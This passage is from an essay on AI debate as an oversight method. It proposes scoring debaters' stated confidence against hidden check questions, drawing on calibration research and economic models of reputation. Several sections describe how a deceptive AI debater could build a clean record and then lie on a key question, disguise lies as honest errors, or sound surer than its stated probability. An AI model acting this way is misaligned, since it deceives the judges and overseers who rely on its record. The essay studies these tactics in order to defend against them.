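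They tested this in three further experiments. In the first, both candidates reacted to their low scores by saying they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated each man's believability from 1 to 6. The confident man got 3.63 if he had only acted confident, but 2.33 if he had said he did well.

The next experiment varied how easily a man could deny that his manner expressed confidence in his answers. All participants watched the same silent behaviour, a man tapping at a tablet while nodding smoothly or hesitating. Some were told that he was taking the emotion test, and others that he was rating products online. Before the scores came out, 83% of one group and 77% of the other chose the confident man. Afterwards, 63% of those who thought he had been rating products still chose him, compared with 47% of those who thought he had been taking the test. The same nodding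 hurt him more when people could connect it to something he had got wrong. He lost his large lead in the test group, though 47% is too close to half to show that participants had turned against him.

In the last experiment, students played managers and watched five-second clips of two advisers recommending decisions. One adviser sounded sure of both decisions, while the second sounded sure of one and hesitant about the other. Each adviser proved right once and wrong once. With the sound on, so that students could hear which decision each tone went with, the share who thought the confident adviser was better at the job fell from 83% to 45%. It fell from 71% to 42% when the advisers had also stated their confidence in writing, and from 73% to 56% with the sound off.

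The students who watched without sound still inferred that the confident adviser was surer of his decisions, so they weren't just responding to a relaxed manner unrelated to the task. But even for them, his advantage mostly disappeared after the outcomes, when they rated the two advisers about equally competent (3.50 and 3.53). The last experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier ones that confidence still helps an adviser after it is shown to be unjustified. It does support the narrower point that people punish confidence more when they can tie it to a particular error.

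Plausible deniability reconciles most of the evidence. Witnesses lost credibility because they had committed to a specific fact, such as the time a thief left a room, but group members who showed confidence through their posture kept their status because nobody could tie it to a particular claim.

Price and Stone's financial advisers fit this pattern less well, because they gave exact probabilities and people still preferred the overconfident one. This is probably because an adviser can excuse any single miss at 95% as bad luck, and the excuse becomes implausible only when someone counts the misses. If his forecasts deserved 95% and were independent, he would miss eight or more out of 24 about once in 70,000 tries. A student comparing two columns of forecasts may never do that calculation, and may notice only that both advisers were often right and that one sounded more certain.

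### Emphatic prose in a written debate

An AI debater has no posture or voice, but it can write emphatically without committing itself to anything, because words can be as deniable as gestures. Tenney and colleagues cite the driver who offers a police officer a deniable bribe by asking whether there is some way to "take care of" a ticket. Moore and Bazerman similarly argue that it was safer for Joe Biden to promise to "build back better" than to promise a particular rate of economic growth.

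The dishonest debater in the pipe coating dispute could write that chemists have understood the bonding process for decades and that worries about cracking are overblown. That may persuade the city official as effectively as "99%" would. But if the coating cracks, the claim can't count against the debater's track record, because the debater never said how likely cracking was.

This is an inference from studies of people, and the analogy is imperfect. Tenney and colleagues compared explicit written claims with videos and live meetings, but did not test vague, forceful writing. They argue that people escape blame for their manner partly because observers struggle to describe it to others, whereas a judge can quote a debater's prose exactly. The judge still can't say what probability the prose amounted to.

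Even if every claim must come with a number, a debater could protect its calibration record by stating 65% and still win over the judge by writing as though the claim were certain. This mismatch need not be deliberate. Moore and Bazerman report experiments in which the assertiveness of people's tone was only weakly related to how confident they said they were. Organisers could guard against the mismatch by asking an independent reader to estimate, from the prose alone, how sure the debater sounds, and then scoring that estimate alongside the stated number. The record would then show whether a debater regularly sounds 95% sure when it states 65%.

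An honest debater can still sound confident. Moore and Bazerman describe research by Gaertig and Simmons, who found that advisers lost credibility when they claimed certainty about inherently uncertain events such as sports results. The most credible advisers stated a probability confidently. A debater could say firmly that the evidence supports a 65% chance of cracking.

Moore and Bazerman also advise voters to ask leaders for predictions specific enough to bet on. For example, the first head of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British government unit, overcame sceptics by promising to disband it after two years if it returned less than ten times its cost. A judge could ask debaters for similar commitments. Neither side can settle in advance whether the coating will crack within ten years, but each could predict what share of the samples will have cracked after six more months in the laboratory,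 and the city could check those predictions.

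## The proposal to mix questions with known answers into debates

Check questions would give the city official a track record for each debater in the pipe coating dispute. The record is useful only if the debaters can't tell which of their answers will count towards it.

The protocol has six steps:

1. The organisers collect check questions.
2. They shuffle these among the questions they can't settle, so that neither the debaters nor the judge can tell which is which.
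3. The debaters argue every question in the same way, and attach a probability to each answer and each important claim.
4. After the judge's verdict, the organisers reveal the outcomes of the check questions.
5. They score each debater by comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes.
6. In later debates, they show the judge either the raw record or a corrected reading of the debater's confidence, like the 75% that replaced debater A's 90%.

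### Choosing and hiding the check questions

A check question works best when the organisers have the answer and the debaters don't. If a debater has seen the answer in its training data, the question tests its memory more than its judgment. To find such questions, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), a study of panels of human experts, recommends describing the impractical experiment that would settle the real question. This often brings to mind similar experiments that have been done but not published.

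For the pipe coating, the impractical experiment is to bury a coated pipe and wait ten years. Other towns have in effect done this with older coatings, and their maintenance records may never have gone online. The city would still need to disguise the question. If it asks whether a coating cracked between 2010 and 2020, the debaters can tell from the past tense that this is a check question. The city could instead give them the laboratory results from 2010, leave out the product's name, and ask whether the coating will crack within ten years.

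Check questions also need to be as hard as the real ones. Suppose a debater states 95% confidence in every answer, but is right 98% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. If four out of five check questions are easy, it will be right on about 90% of them and look nearly calibrated, even though it is badly overconfident on hard questions.

A higher share of check questions deters dishonesty better but requires more debates. In the earlier model of confidence as a pledge, this share sets s, the chance that someone checks a claim. If one question in ten is a check, the dishonest debater in the pipe coating dispute is deterred only if its loss of reputation is more than 15 times its gain in persuasion. If half are checks, the loss only has to be more than three times the gain, but the city has to run two debates for every answer it needs. The city could start with a high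 share and lower it once the record is long enough. This assumes that the debater can't recognise the check questions, because otherwise s is zero on the questions the city needs answered.

Organisers should reveal an outcome to the judge only after the verdict, and may want to keep it from the debaters for longer. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, points out that experts who see the true values keep falling outside their ranges may widen the ranges on later questions. He would rather find experts who don't need that feedback. If a debater adjusts partway through a series, its record mixes its calibration before and after the change. Announcing outcomes after each debate also reveals which questions were checks, and a debater that remembers earlier debates could learn to spot them. To train debaters to be candid, organisers have to let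 the outcomes affect the training, but each retrained version then needs a new record.

### Showing the judge a record or a corrected figure

Organisers can give the judge a debater's record to interpret, or work out how often the debater has been right at each level of confidence and show only that. The choice matters most when the record is surprising. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of one model debated whether statements had support in the evidence. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those given with 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time. A judge who lowered every confidence level by the same amount would still have put more trust in the second group, which was right less often.

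Two standard formulas for correcting confidence would treat such a record differently. Histogram binning sorts past claims into bands by stated confidence, then replaces each new figure with the share of claims in its band that came true. It would change a 95% from these agents to 58%, but it needs many checked claims in every band. Platt scaling fits one smooth curve to the whole record, much like the straight line in log odds that Li and Steyvers use. It can work with fewer claims, but the curve can only rise or only fall, so it can't fit a record in which accuracy rises with confidence and then drops.

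*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tested both formulas in debates where AI agents stated their confidence to each other. Platt scaling was fairly robust, while the benefit of histogram binning was doubtful. Correcting the agents' stated confidence did not consistently improve the final answers.

Judges can also draw the wrong conclusion from a few check results. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two AI debaters argued about invented countries, working from a page-long description. The AI judge did not have it, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims.

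| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater's wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, smaller judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge mostly went wrong when the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. The smaller judge more often picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater to check and, once the checking model confirmed it, decided that this debater had the better argument. These checks concerned claims in the current debate, but a judge could make the smaller judge's mistake with a track record too, by trusting a debater about pipes because it was once right about something unrelated.

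Zonca and colleagues found that people make poor use of an adviser's characteristics even when told about them, which is another reason to give the judge a corrected figure. But a formula applies the same correction to every claim at a given confidence, whereas a judge may notice that a question about ten years of wear is unlike any of the check questions. I expect the best display to combine the two, for example by telling the judge that this debater's 99% claims about materials were true 11 times out of 20.

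### What debate researchers have tried

No published AI debate experiment appears to have combined these steps, though parts of the idea have appeared separately. Irving and colleagues first suggested that debaters state a confidence for each point. The newest experiments vary other parts of the method. Carro and colleagues had groups of three to seven judges vote or deliberate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave a weak judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Michael and colleagues compared stated probabilities with outcomes, but for judges rather than debaters. They concluded that debate can help improve judges' calibration, though judges may need more training to avoid overconfidence when they feel most sure.

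Earlier work at OpenAI tried to expose dishonest debaters through the rules of the debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 debates between people about physics puzzles, in which dishonest debaters escaped criticism by claiming to have meant whatever suited them. To prevent this, the team let each debater cross-examine several copies of its opponent that couldn't communicate with one another. A debater that had left its claims vague would then contradict itself. But a dishonest debater with a consistent story about the coating could survive cross-examination if the city official couldn't see the flaw in it. A record of claims made with 99% confidence that turned out to be false would still count against that debater.

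Track records do appear in a neighbouring line of research, where several AI agents discuss a question to reach a shared answer. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, give each agent a memory of past debates and of which responses in them were right. To decide how far to trust another agent's response, the system retrieves similar past situations and computes

c = Σ (similarity × correct) / Σ similarity

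Here "similarity" is how closely the agent's current response resembles its response in a past case, and "correct" is 1 if that past response was right and 0 if it was wrong. If three past responses have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first and third were right, then c is (0.9 + 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.70. The system labels a response "high confidence" if c is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45. The method beat earlier ones on tests of mathematics, economics, engineering and factual judgment, and both the memory and the labels contributed to the improvement.

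The similarity weights are a good way to match topics, since the most relevant parts of the record count most. But the system scores how often an agent was right and ignores its stated confidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the same label whether it claims 70% or 99% confidence. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also combines an agent's reputation with an assessment of its current answer, because an agent could earn a good reputation and then use it to promote a wrong answer.

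### Training a judge and scoring a debater

The closest design within AI debate research comes from Anthropic and New York University. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research plan by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham in which the judge trains on questions whose answers the experimenters know, working with a fixed population of debaters. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman explained that judges would first get extensive feedback in subjects where people can check the answers, then judge debates in much harder ones. He called the transfer to harder subjects "a big open question".

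In Anthropic's experiments, versions of Claude 2 played every role. As in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, only the debaters could read the stories that the questions were about, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Each debater wrote a single argument for its assigned answer and earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured that answer. Meanwhile, the judge learned from 1,586 questions to predict the correct answer.

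On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second model, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The judge had therefore learned something about reading debates, beyond how to guess likely answers. It still did much worse when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer.

This approach uses known answers to teach the judge which kinds of argument tend to be sound, and the judge can apply that to any debater that argues in a similar way. Scoring instead uses them to build a record for one particular debater, without changing the judge. In the pipe coating dispute, a trained judge could look for good sources and gaps in the reasoning. If neither side made a complete case, the judge should answer 50%, which Bowman regards as the right outcome. A judge with the debaters'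 records would have more evidence, even if the two arguments looked equally good.

A debater's track record has to be updated as the debater changes. Anthropic's debater was learning at the same time as the judge, so a record from the start of training would have described a weaker debater than the one at step 50. The same model also argued both sides of each debate, so both sides would have shared one record. The two approaches can use the same questions. If the debaters had attached probabilities to their claims, the 1,586 training questions would have given them a long record as well as training the judge.

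According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier experiments agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time. This was another reason to train judges, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a trained judge that was itself well calibrated. Such a judge may still be unable to estimate how well calibrated the debaters are.

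### Cooke's classical model

Outside AI, people have scored experts on questions with known answers for decades. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, introduced one such method, the "classical model", in the 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Cooke calls check questions "seed questions". They come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers when they respond. One panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (200 had). For every question, each expert gives low, middle and high figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures form four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

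The calibration score measures how well the results match those shares:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Calibration score = the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least D

N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. D is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

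The information score rewards narrow ranges. In the simplest case, an expert's information on one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the question's whole range that interval i covers. The whole range includes every expert's figures and the true value, with some margin. The information score is the average of I over the questions. Experts can raise it simply by moving their figures closer together, so it means little without the calibration score. Cooke multiplies the two to get an expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

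Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, and the analyst rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 100. For simplicity, assume the first expert always answers 20, 50 and 80, and the second always answers 45, 50 and 55.

| | Wide ranges (20, 50, 80) | Narrow ranges (45, 50, 55) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| D | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
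| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.187 | 0.025 |
| Share of the weight, with no cut-off | 88% | 12% |

Half of the true values fell outside the second expert's 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should have. The second expert's information score is nearly eight times higher than the first's, but the calibration score is nearly sixty times lower, so the first expert gets most of the weight. Cooke notes that calibration usually dominates. With a cut-off of 0.05, the second expert would get no weight. The scheme needs a cut-off to ensure that experts get their best long-run score only by stating what they really believe. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score.

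Debaters usually make yes-or-no claims, but the same test can be adapted to two outcomes, with one degree of freedom. In the earlier example, debaters A (90% confident every time, right on 15 of 20 claims) and B (70% confident, right on 14) had the same Brier score. Cooke's calibration score is about 0.055 for A and 1 for B, because B's accuracy matched its confidence exactly. A has a higher information score because its claims are bolder (0.37 against 0.08, measured against a 50% baseline), but B still gets about 80% of the weight.

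Cooke objects to adding up claim-by-claim scores such as Brier's. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of someone who says an unfamiliar coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. That person's total score is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that the probability was badly wrong.

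The classical model then uses these weights to average the debaters' estimates. Suppose the honest debater in the pipe coating dispute has B's record and the dishonest one has A's. With equal weights, the chance of cracking is 33%, the average of the honest debater's 65% and the dishonest debater's 1%. With Cooke's weights, it is about 52%. This only just favors the honest debater, because the classical model changes how much each expert's figures count but doesn't correct the figures. A method that corrected them would also lower the dishonest debater's 99% confidence against cracking before taking the average.

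### Tests on held-back questions

Panels rarely learn the answers to their real questions, so researchers test the method by holding back some of the seed questions. If there are ten, they set the weights using eight, test the weighted panel on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored panels by multiplying calibration by information, and the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 studies. If weighting made no difference, 26 or more wins would occur about once in a thousand tries. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted panel won in 42.

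The weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equally weighted panel's on the questions that analysts had used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the held-back questions in the 33 studies. That smaller improvement came entirely from sharper answers. In the 49 studies, weighted panels had a lower average calibration score on held-back questions than equally weighted ones (0.43 compared with 0.54). Colson and Cooke found that weighting roughly doubled the information score, about the same as halving the width of a 90% range. A city that wants a definite answer may accept some loss of calibration in return, but it shouldn't expect weighting to make the combined answer better calibrated.

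Results also varied widely between studies. The weighted panel's combined score on held-back questions was less than half the equally weighted panel's in a study about surgical procedures in San Diego, but more than seven times as high in one about errors by flight crews. Weighting helped most when the panel had at least one very good expert. Among the 49 studies, the weighted panel's score was typically 2.1 times the equally weighted panel's if the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 times if not. A debate has only two experts, and if both are badly overconfident, weighting them by their records can't help much.

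Cooke and colleagues also looked at panels' single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the weighted panel and 1.46 times that of a panel that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights, so most of the gain came from asking for ranges. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle figures was 533, while combining their ranges, with or without the weights, gave an estimate close to the true value of 200. Debate organisers might similarly gain something from stated probabilities before they have any track record to go with them.

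### Criticisms of the classical model

Robert Clemen (2008) was the first to ask whether Cooke's weights would help on new questions. He held back one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that the weighted panel did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng ran the same kind of test on larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage across a set of 28, then no significant difference across a set of 40.

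Colson and Cooke reply that holding back one question at a time is unfair to weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts get equal weight, and the panel's forecast is a sensible 50%. If the analyst holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses include one extra head, which makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance. Holding back a head likewise lowers the panel's forecast for heads to 32%. Each held-back toss therefore counts against the panel, even though the weights based on all the tosses were reasonable. Clemen's test could miss a real advantage of weighting for this reason, though the argument doesn't establish that there is one.

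Other critics suspect that differences between experts are mostly noise. An expert may be tired that day, or happen to get seed questions that suit them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5% of shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really are better calibrated, though the researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

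An individual expert's weight can still be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated the weights using every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it, depending on the group. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights. In a debate, a different choice of check questions could therefore reverse which debater the judge trusts more. Cooke or his collaborators also carried out most of the favourable tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

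Finally, Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues advise including someone on the team who knows the subject and can help find good seed questions. They say the hardest part is finding analysts who can explain the method to the people who will use the results. An AI system could do some of this work for debates, but the organisers would have to make sure the debaters never saw the questions it produced.

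### Known-answer questions in crowd work

Companies that pay large numbers of people online to label images or text face a simpler version of the problem. They often mix in "gold" questions with known answers and drop workers who get too many wrong. This mainly catches carelessness. Barnes and colleagues moved away from using online workers as debate judges partly because the workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even after screening. Companies usually record only whether an answer to a gold question was right, so they can't tell a worker who is unsure from one who is confidently wrong. Debate organisers could also use check questions to decide which judges to rely on, since the judges' verdicts on them can be marked right or wrong too.

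## The objection that a good record can be built and then spent

A track record helps the judge only if a debater that was honest on the check questions will also be honest on the question that matters. That assumption is fair for a debater that is merely careless or overconfident, but it may fail for one that wants the judge to believe a particular falsehood, because a good record makes the falsehood more persuasive. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in models of advisers who care about their reputations, and some of the results are discouraging even for honest advisers.

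### Telling the truth until a lie pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser can't establish good intentions by talking about them, and becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests does this anyway. A hostile adviser, who wants the decision-maker to choose badly, does it to build trust, then lies once the benefit of lying exceeds the value of the reputation it will destroy.

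Suppose a hostile debater has 20 debates on minor questions before the one about the pipe coating. A successful lie is worth 1 to it in a minor debate and 30 in the pipe coating debate. If a single exposed lie would end the judge's trust, lying early risks 30 to gain 1. The debater therefore tells the truth in all 20 minor debates and has a perfect record when it lies about the pipe coating.

How much a clean record should reassure the judge depends on how likely a hostile debater would be to produce the same record. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the debater is equally likely to be honest or hostile. If hostile debaters lie on one question in five, ten true statements raise the chance that this debater is honest to 90%. If hostile debaters always save their lie for an important question, the chance stays at 50% however many minor questions the judge checks.

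People use this tactic, and it works. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), a sender gave a receiver information in each of 20 periods, one of which, the key period, counted for more than the others. The receiver acted on the information and then learned whether the sender had lied. Some receivers faced human senders who wanted them to decide wrongly, while others faced a machine that always told the truth. The published version (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) reports that in roughly a quarter of cases the human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This earned more on average than any other strategy the researchers observed. Most receivers who had seen no lies before the key period showed no caution when it came.

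Fully rational players would have behaved differently. The results fit a model in which three quarters of participants reason only coarsely about what others will do. A city official who sees a debater's spotless record might likewise become less careful just when the debater has the most to gain.

### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

The hostile debater in the example could lie only once, because the judge would recognise the lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers, such as company insiders and market gurus, whose information is sometimes wrong. Honest advisers then make false statements too, so the public can't be sure that a false statement was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

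Suppose honest advisers are right 80% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but says the opposite of what it suggests in one statement out of four, and so is right 65% of the time. If a client starts out thinking the two types equally likely, one false statement lowers the chance that the adviser is honest from 50% to 36%, and three true statements in a row bring it back above 50%. An opportunist who lies only once in 20 statements is right 77% of the time, which is very hard to tell from 80%.

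A debater that forecasts how materials will age will sometimes be wrong, even if it is perfectly honest. It can also choose where to mislead. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports an experiment in which some lies would later be exposed and others would remain deniable. When participants had a reputation to protect, they switched from detectable lies to deniable ones. A debater could similarly exaggerate only on questions whose answers will never be known.

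### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Reputation can also distort the advice of people who mean well. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who may share the decision-maker's aims or be biased towards one decision. One example is a financial adviser who may secretly want to sell off surplus shares. The client hears the advice, invests, sees how the shares perform and revises his opinion of the adviser before they meet again.

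In the final meeting, the adviser has no reason to protect her reputation, so an unbiased adviser says what her information suggests and a biased one always says "buy". Suppose an unbiased adviser's information is right 80% of the time. If the client thinks there is a 50% chance that she is unbiased, hearing "buy" makes him 60% confident that the shares are worth buying. If he thinks there is a 90% chance, he becomes 75% confident. Even an adviser who cares only about the client's welfare therefore wants a good reputation, because it gives her later advice more weight.

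If both kinds of adviser behaved this way in the first meeting too, the client's belief that the adviser is unbiased would start at 50% and change as follows.

| Advice | How the shares perform | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Buy" | Well | 44% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 17% |
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 100% |

The adviser loses some trust when she says "buy", even if she turns out to be right, because biased advisers say it more often. If she cares enough about being trusted later, she will say "don't buy" even when her information favours buying. The client then learns less from either answer, and Morris proves that when her concern for her reputation is strong enough, the advice conveys no information.

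He doesn't conclude that clients should ignore track records. Concern for reputation also makes biased advisers more honest in the first meeting, and their advice then can reveal which kind of adviser they are. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, depending on the numbers.

Morris's adviser is biased towards a decision, but something similar could happen with stated confidence. If judges learn that bluffers usually say 99%, a debater with excellent grounds for 99% loses some trust by saying so, even when it is right, so it might say 80%. The Brier score would discourage this only weakly, since saying 80% instead of 99% worsens the expected score by just 0.036.

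In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study unbiased experts who only want to seem well informed. An evaluator sees each expert's report, later learns the truth, and judges the expert's ability by comparing them. Even so, in almost every version of the model, experts reveal only part of what they know.

Suppose everyone starts out 90% sure that the pipe coating won't crack, and an expert's private evidence points the right way 75% of the time. If the evidence points to cracking, the expert's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 25%. The coating is still three times as likely to hold as to crack, so an expert who wants to look accurate says it won't crack. An expert whose evidence points the other way puts the risk at about 4% and gives the same answer, so the city can't tell which estimate the expert holds. With evidence of this quality, such experts report which way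 their evidence points only if everyone's starting estimate is between 25% and 75%.

The distortion can also run the other way. Better experts have better information, so they tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts want to exaggerate in examples where they know their own ability and the evaluator expects them to state their beliefs truthfully. Exaggeration is the more worrying case for debate, where the organisers ask for a probability.

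Organisers can partly remedy this by committing to a proper scoring rule, which the evaluator in this model cannot do. The rule has to be proper because other rules can reward misreporting. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Bayarri and DeGroot in which experts gain influence according to the probability they gave to what actually happened, and those experts do best by reporting something other than their real beliefs. Even under a proper rule, the temptation to misreport returns if the debater also cares what the judge concludes about its ability, which is another reason to show the judge a corrected figure instead of the raw record.

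### Advisers who hold back

These models assume that advisers calculate the value of their reputations. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, tested whether people give up profitable advice to stay credible. The 690 participants worked in groups of five investors and one adviser. In each round, an investor could keep 7 tokens or invest them, which paid one token for each person investing plus the quality of the project, a random number from 0 to 5. Even if all five invested, they lost money at a quality of 0 or 1 and broke even at 2. The adviser had a usually accurate estimate of the quality and earned 10 tokens if everyone invested and 2 if not, except at a quality of 0, when investment hurt the adviser too. So at a quality of 1, the adviser gained from a recommendation that cost the investors money.

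Each adviser advised the same group for 20 rounds. Of the 84 advisers in the four main versions of the experiment, 44 consistently held back some recommendations that would have paid them at once, and only 12 consistently made every such recommendation. The other 28 followed no clear rule. Holding back paid off in groups that had previously invested little. In those groups, advisers who held back only when their estimate was 0 or 1 were more than twice as likely as the rest to earn above the median.

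After an adviser gave bad advice by recommending a project of quality 0 or 1, fewer investors followed that adviser's next two recommendations to invest, though the effect had faded by the third. Advisers then moved to new groups, which saw a table of their past recommendations and results. When an adviser with no bad advice on record recommended investing, an average of 4.08 of the five investors did so, compared with 2.92 for advisers who had given bad advice at least twice. Some of these advisers had just been unlucky, and the penalty remained when the researchers looked only at bad advice that came from misleading estimates.

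The study is good evidence that a visible record can restrain people and follow them to a new audience. It is weaker evidence about a debater planning one big lie, because the temptation to lie was equally strong in every round. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, where one period mattered more than the rest, the most profitable strategy was to build trust and then exploit it.

An adviser's credibility in the investment game also depended on whether investors believed the rest of the group would follow the advice. Each investor earned more when others invested too. When investors could see the adviser's estimate, an average of 4.00 investors followed each recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 when only the adviser could see it. Some of the punishment may therefore reflect doubts about other investors.

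### Checking one point at random

A judge who can verify a few claims doesn't have to rely entirely on the debater's reputation. If the debater can't predict which claims the judge will verify, every false claim risks being caught, including those in the most important debate. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a single check.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes and a listener who should say yes only if the facts justify it. Suppose a debater deserves to win only if at least two of three laboratory tests came out in its favour, and all eight patterns of results are equally likely. The judge has time to check only one test result. A judge who checks none will be wrong half the time.

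Under the best rule, the debater names two tests that it says were favourable, and the judge tosses a coin to choose one, looks it up and accepts the debater's case if the result is favourable. A debater with two or three favourable results always wins, and one with none always loses. A debater with exactly one names it along with an unfavourable one and wins half the time. Three of the eight patterns have exactly one favourable result, so the judge errs in 3/8 × 1/2 of cases, or 18.75%. The best rule without a coin toss errs in 25% of cases, because a dishonest debater knows what the judge will look up.

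Glazer and Rubinstein show that when only two facts matter, the listener never needs more randomness than a fair coin and never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. If a share d of speakers deserve a yes, refusing everyone gives an error rate of d. Checking one of the two facts at random gives an error rate of at most (1 − d)/2, because speakers who deserve a yes always pass and the others pass at most half the time. The smaller of these two rates is never above one third. The listener in this model can punish a liar only by refusing the request, so speakers lie whenever it might work.

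Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that one random check can sometimes reveal everything. In one example, a firm wants to know a programmer's skill in mathematics and coding, but can test only one. The programmer wants the firm to think the sum of the two is as high as possible. The firm asks what share of that sum comes from mathematics, then uses the answer as the probability of giving the mathematics test.

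Suppose the programmer's skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding. The honest answer is two thirds, because mathematics makes up 0.6 of the total 0.9. If the firm gives the mathematics test and finds 0.6, it infers that coding is half that, 0.3. If it gives the coding test and finds 0.3, it infers that mathematics is 0.6. Either way, it learns both skills and gets the correct total.

The programmer could pretend to be equally good at both and answer one half. A mathematics test would then lead the firm to believe the total is 1.2, and a coding test would lead it to believe the total is 0.6. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is again 0.9. Any other false answer gives the same average, so the programmer gains nothing by lying.

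The method also works if the programmer states both skills. The firm then tests one, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the claimed total. A programmer with 0.6 in mathematics and no coding skill might claim 0.6 and 0.3. Two times in three, the firm tests mathematics and believes the whole claim. Otherwise it tests coding, discovers the lie and treats the programmer as worthless. The expected impression is 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6, the same as for an honest claim.

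Carroll and Egorov prove that when separate points add up like this, no other testing probabilities reveal everything. A judge who can make only a few spot-checks should therefore check a claim more often the more it adds to the debater's case, and every claim that adds anything must have some chance of being checked. A judge can use this method for claims about what the laboratory tests showed, but not for claims about the state of the coating in ten years.

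How well a judge can deter overclaiming also depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a debater's case has two steps and is worthless unless both hold, and the judge can check only one. A debater with only one step right gains everything by claiming both, and the judge can deter it only by always checking the wrong step. Either step could be the wrong one, so a single check can't deter both kinds of debater. If either step would be enough by itself, the judge can simply check the one that the debater presents as stronger. Many technical arguments are chains in which each step depends on the others, so debaters who make them are harder to police than those who offer several independent pieces of evidence.

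Carroll and Egorov also assume that the speaker knows the facts exactly and that a check reveals them without error. If tests are even slightly noisy, the version based on explicit claims stops working, because honest speakers also fail them. The version in which the programmer chooses the probabilities can still reveal almost everything in an example with a small amount of noise. One random check can therefore expose an invented test result, but an inflated probability shows up only over many claims.

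### How large the penalty has to be

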